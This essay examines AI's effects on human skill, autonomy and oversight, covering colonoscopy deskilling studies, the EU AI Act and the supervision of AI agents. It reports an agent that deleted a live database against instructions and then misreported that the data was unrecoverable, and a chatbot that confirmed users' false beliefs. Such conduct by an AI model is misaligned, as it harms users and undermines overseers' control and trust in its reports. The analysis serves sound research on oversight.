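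Wen Wen, Atsushi Yamashita and Hajime Asama reported a contrary result in 2015. People steered a dot towards a target, and in some trials the computer ignored any command that would have sent it the wrong way. They had less real control in these trials, but they performed better and felt more in control.

These experiments involve button presses and last minutes, so they are weak evidence about someone who has relied on an AI system for years. It is also unclear what binding measures. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that the perceived gap shrinks when a machine presses the button, which suggests binding partly reflects a belief about cause and effect. Still, Wen's result is a good reason not to treat a feeling of control as proof of control, especially when things are going well.

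### Endoscopists without their AI

The most discussed evidence about skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

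Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of about 28 years' experience at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. A fall this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

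Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

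Other figures in the study also leave room for doubt. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its initial rate had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it, although this difference could be due to chance. AI assistance usually raises the rate, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse.

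A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

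The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less watchful rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Osmani likewise doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors is roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%.

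Training with AI might improve doctors' later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 unaided examinations by each of six doctors, three of whom had trained with AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, against 30.3% for the others. This result is less precise than a sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because each group had only three doctors and one especially careful doctor could account for much of the gap.

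In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". If AI helps a doctor spot growths, the doctor might pay more attention to exposing every part of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. This is reasonable in principle, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. The study's researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI degrades the abilities people need to oversee it, which goes further than this evidence allows.

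A randomized experiment with students gives stronger evidence of harm than the Polish study, though it concerns skills that the students had not yet acquired. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics exercises. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

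### Distortion in conversations with Claude

Measuring autonomy is harder, because researchers rarely know what a person values. Sharma and colleagues, including researchers at Claude's maker, Anthropic, tried to measure it by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. A Claude model rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe", so that the researchers did not have to read people's messages.

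Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a person's belief that spies or relatives were persecuting them. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Some people asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. The higher rate for relationships fits the narrower argument about autonomy, since questions about relationships depend heavily on a person's own values.

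These figures are for *potential* harm, and someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may agree with all of it. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people in the second group regretted messages they had sent, and one phrase they used was "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not tell the chatbot.

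Users did not seem to mind the risk. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not determine why. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and a thumbs-up may only mean that someone got the help they asked for. But a company that trained its chatbot to earn immediate approval could unintentionally make this problem worse.

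The ratings are uncertain. In the study, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-point scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and examines conversations one at a time, so it cannot show how anyone changed over months of use.

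### Which losses matter

People often give up skills without regret. Few calculator users wish they were still quick at long division, and most would make the same choice again if they knew exactly what they had lost. The philosopher John Christman proposed a similar test for desires, asking whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. The woman with the fitness tracker might pass if she decided that counting steps had been a useful way to get fit, but she would fail if she realised she had been pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach a target when she needed sleep.

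A person's willingness to lose a skill justifies losing it only when she alone bears the loss. An endoscopist may be happy to let AI spot adenomas, but her patients suffer if she misses one when the system is off. Supervisors of automated systems therefore have less freedom than users to let their skills lapse, which is why airlines make pilots practise flying by hand whether or not they want to.

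Losses are less serious when people can reverse them. A driver can switch off the satnav for a few weeks and relearn her city, and the Norwegian trial suggests that doctors who stop using AI may do as well as before. It is harder to make up for never having learned a skill, as some of the Turkish students may find. Decisions can be harder still to undo. Someone who ended a marriage because a chatbot called her husband a narcissist may be unable to repair it, even after she regains her own judgement.

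Losses that people cannot notice are probably the most worrying, because nobody can decide to accept or reverse a change they don't know about. Most of the people Sharma and colleagues identified as having adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. Shaw and Nave's chatbot users were more confident than people working alone, despite the wrong answers they received. Approval ratings or a feeling of control would not necessarily reveal these losses.

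People can check their skills by occasionally working without the system and comparing the results, as the endoscopy studies did. Values are harder to check, because there is no measure, like a detection rate, of whether a decision was one's own. The woman with the job offer could write down what she thinks before she asks the chatbot, and reread it afterwards. If she has changed her mind, she can ask herself which consideration changed it and whether it still seems important the next day. She could also talk to her father, who may have views about how much she should give up for him.

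## What meaningful human oversight requires

When an automated system makes decisions about people, governments and companies usually promise that a human will check the decisions. *Human oversight* means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an automated system. For example, a city might use an AI system to rank 400 families waiting for social housing, and have an official approve the list before anyone gets a flat. Her approval shows that a person took part, but not that she could have noticed a mistake or done anything about it.

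### Before, during and after

Oversight can begin long before the official sees a list. The city can test the system on old cases, limit what it may decide, or reject it. While the system is in use, the official can read a family's file and move the family up the list. Later, the city can review who got the flats, correct mistakes, and change the system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single results, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many results. It adds a further layer for enforcing laws and contracts. An official who sees one ranked list of families at a time could easily miss that those new to the city always end up near the bottom. An analyst who compared a year's lists would probably notice. Real-time oversight is impossible for some machines. An airbag has to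 inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so people can only test the design beforehand and investigate failures afterwards.

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is hard to establish, because the city would have to know what would have happened without the official. Other researchers have tried to work out what effective oversight needs, so that an organisation can plan for it.

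### Tracking and tracing

The demand for *meaningful* control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. The group worried that a soldier would be considered in control of a weapon even if he fired whenever a computer prompted him.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can always be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that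 others may hold them responsible for what it does.

Whether a system tracks something depends on what it would do if things were different. In one example, a program learns to tell pictures of wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolves are standing in snow. It would call a husky in snow a wolf, so however high its score, it is tracking the background rather than the animal.

Tracing means holding a person responsible for a harm because of a choice they made earlier. A drunk driver may be in no state to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. An engineer or a manager can similarly be responsible for what a system does years later, if they understood what they were putting into use.

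Suppose the city wants families in dangerous homes to come first, but its system estimates need partly from how often a family has contacted the housing office. A family whose ceiling collapsed yesterday has called only once, so it stays near the bottom of the list. The ranking does not track the city's reasons unless the official hears about the ceiling and moves the family up. Tracing can fail even when several people are involved. The official may know nothing about the system except the list it produces, its developer may know nothing about housing policy, and the manager who bought it may have understood neither. In that case, the city can blame the official who signed the decision, even though the official did not understand what would happen.

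These conditions apply to the whole arrangement, not only to the person supervising it, so an airbag can meet them without a supervisor. Meeting them does not guarantee good results. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue a bad goal, and that people may disagree about whose reasons it should track.

### What the official needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the supervisor instead. They argue that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

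| Condition | What it means | How the housing official could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | She can object to the list, but her manager ignores objections |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy | She sees names and ranks but no files |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | She has an hour for 400 families, or nine seconds each |
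| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risks | Her bonus depends on how many lists she approves |

The table is most useful for identifying which remedy would help. Explanations of the ranks will not help the official if she has nine seconds for each family, and more time will not help her if she cannot change the list. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, so she need not know how the system's parts produce a rank, provided she can recognise a badly placed family and knows how to move it.

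Supervisors' intentions are the hardest of these to design for. No screen layout will stop someone with a conflict of interest from doing the job badly, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage supervisors to care about it. A simpler remedy would be for the city to stop paying the official per list.

### The moral crumple zone

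According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for what happens if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An official who could not change the list, or had no way of knowing that it was wrong, would not normally deserve the blame for it, though she may be blamed anyway.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even though they had little control over it. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, whose pilots had to make sense of a failure that the automation had left them badly prepared for.

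It can be hard to decide how much blame a human overseer deserves for an accident. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking down while her phone streamed a television programme. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez could have braked and knew that watching the road was her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had left her alone to monitor a system that seldom required her to intervene, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier that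 people do this badly.

People without a real choice seem to feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone that crashed felt that they had known less, and had contributed less to the crash, than participants who had a choice. An organisation that relies on supervisors without a real choice may therefore get neither careful checking nor anyone it can fairly hold to account.

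### What EU law demands

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The rule, whose text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to supply it in a form that enables supervisors, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

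- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on security cameras. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

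None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the city introduces its ranking system in November 2027, the official may have to wait almost three years for these protections. A bank could keep using an old scoring system indefinitely if it doesn't change the design significantly.

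Of the four conditions, Article 14 deals mostly with causal power and epistemic access. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. However, the provider only has to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that companies will treat this as a duty to tell people that the bias exists. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that such a notice would achieve little, since a general warning did not reliably stop people from following an AI system's mistakes.

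Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 mentions this duty only for the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The developer of the housing system designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the city decides how many lists the official must approve in a day. They find it plausible that the article on choosing supervisors gives the city a similar duty for the causes it controls. Because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, they also think companies should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias, which is a stricter reading than the law's wording on awareness suggests.

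Proving that a company had failed to do so would be difficult. One wrong approval does not show that the official was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Experts might instead examine the records for signs of inattention, such as 400 approvals in four minutes. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a company trying to avoid complaints about automation bias could display so many doubts about its own system that supervisors would begin to reject good results.

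### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer who rejects even a small share of a system's correct results can add more errors than she fixes, because correct results usually far outnumber mistakes. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors fixes 8. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 980 correct results, she adds about 20 new errors. The total is then about 32, compared with 20 if she had approved every case without reading it.

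Let *e* be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct results that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Here the right-hand side is 980/20 = 49, so the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one, but she is only 20 times as likely. If she still caught 40% of the errors, she could overturn at most 8 of the 980 correct results without adding more errors than she removed.

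The more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If it were wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would fix 40 errors and add 18. If it were wrong once in 21 cases, she would add as many errors as she fixed. The physicians in the heart-sound trial were in a similar position while their AI system was working well, since they overruled some of its good advice.

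Some errors are worse than others, and reviewing takes time. If *H* is the harm that each corrected error would have done, *h* the harm of each new error and *k* the cost of reviewing one case, review is worthwhile when

*c* × *e* × *H* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *h* + *k*

Leaving aside the time she spends, the reviewer in the example does more good than harm if the machine's errors are at least two and a half times as bad as her own. This is probably true in face recognition, where a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. That risk is a good reason to have two people confirm each match. If each independently catches 40% of the false matches, together they catch 64%, though they also reject about 4% of the correct ones. But their judgments may not be independent if both see the same confident result.

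The reviewer can also do better by checking fewer cases. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these include 12 of its 20 errors. If she reviewed only those 100, she would fix about 5 errors and add about 2. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the system proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, limiting people's choices this way makes the decisions more accurate. However, nobody reviews the errors that the system makes confidently, which in the example are the 8 among the other 900 cases.

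### Teachers and a wrong mark

*c* and *f* depend on the reviewer, and perhaps also on who she thinks made the mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this second possibility with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of the five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system, and asked the teachers to give their own mark.

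When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI system had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the teachers as less likely to correct a harsh mark from an AI system, but the experiment measured how far their marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers made a correction.

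The label's effect was modest compared with the errors that remained in both groups. The original mark was 3 points too low, and even the teachers who blamed a colleague ended up nearly 1.5 points away from the fair mark. They had the information and were free to give any mark, so they seem to have had both epistemic access and causal power. Sterz and colleagues could reply that a teacher swayed by a number on the page lacks self-control. But then a school could find out whether its teachers met the conditions only by testing them on known mistakes. This is a reason to judge oversight by its results, as Gaube and colleagues do.

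It is less clear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI system. Goulas and colleagues think that strictness makes the system seem competent, and calculate that its perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated even a harsh AI system as less able than a colleague, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The effect appeared mainly among younger, better-educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain. No real student's mark was at stake, so teachers might take more care in their own classes. They might also take less care at the end of a long evening of marking.

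Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Her team is developing training to show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to fail.

### Individuals or institutions

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws should rely less on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as telling good recommendations from bad ones. He also thought the policies could do harm, because the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and lets agencies shift blame to front-line staff.

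Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The city would therefore have to test its official before relying on her, perhaps on old lists with known errors. To show with 95% confidence that she overturns fewer than 8 in 980 correct results, the city would need to have her review about 370 correct results without overturning any.

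Reviewers can also introduce unfairness. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently for the same risk scores depending on the defendant's race. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases together.

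The best argument for individual review is that a person can learn facts that nobody entered into the system. An official who hears about the collapsed ceiling can be almost certain that the ranking is wrong for that family, and she has no reason to change the rest of the list. Her ratio of *c* to *f* could be far above 49. Testing the system on past cases cannot replace her review, because those cases cannot include a ceiling that collapses tomorrow.

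Institutions can also be the source of the problem. The Australian government continued Robodebt after tribunal members, who reviewed one person's debt at a time, had ruled against it. Public scrutiny of the kind Green proposes might have stopped the scheme before it began, but a determined government might also have won approval for it. Green's proposal allows individual reviewers if there is evidence that they help. They are likely to help most when they can gather new facts, for instance by telephoning the family, and least when they look at the same data as the system.

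### Supervising AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, without a person directing each one. Many agents ask for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this makes the user a supervisor as well. Someone who has an agent reorganise a company's records, for example, also has to judge whether each command is safe.

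Agents produce plans, written reasoning, commands and results faster than people can read them. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks would take ten hours. Users who approve request after request tend to stop paying close attention, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that users were careless, but people who approve requests that often can easily get out of the habit of reading them.

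Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the mistake. The programmers also grew distant from the code they were reviewing, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

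People supervise automated systems differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have sensibly moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, or they may have become complacent. The figures do not show which mistakes users missed, so they cannot settle the question.

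Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not learn when to trust agents as they did with search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also worry that developers could make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals. Tired users would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the agents would learn to produce more of them. This risk is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

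Many of the proposed remedies would reduce the number of decisions a person must make. An organisation can let an agent do harmless things freely, require approval only for consequential actions, and group related changes so that a person can judge them together. Someone who receives ten risky requests a day has time to examine each one. Other proposals are for supervisors to rotate between tasks or write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Judging first did not improve physicians' performance in the heart-sound trial, so organisations should test such measures before relying on them.

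Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. This would measure *c* directly, and supervisors who missed several could take a break or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff for other purposes.

Supervisors also need something they can check. Lumbroso describes an agent that must choose between two conflicting versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. A user can approve this without learning anything. If the agent adds that the older version referred to a component that no longer exists, the user can look for the reference and infer that the agent should have kept the older version if the component is still there. Lumbroso proposes that agents state, for every consequential choice, what would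 have made them choose differently. An agent may give a false reason, but the user can test it, which a bare report does not allow. The evidence that this is practical comes mainly from Lumbroso's own projects, which he describes as illustrations.

Even an attentive supervisor cannot refuse permission if the system never asks for it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database that the investor Jason Lemkin was using. He had instructed it to make no changes, and it did not ask for permission. Its messages wrongly stated that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered himself. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could no longer damage a live one.
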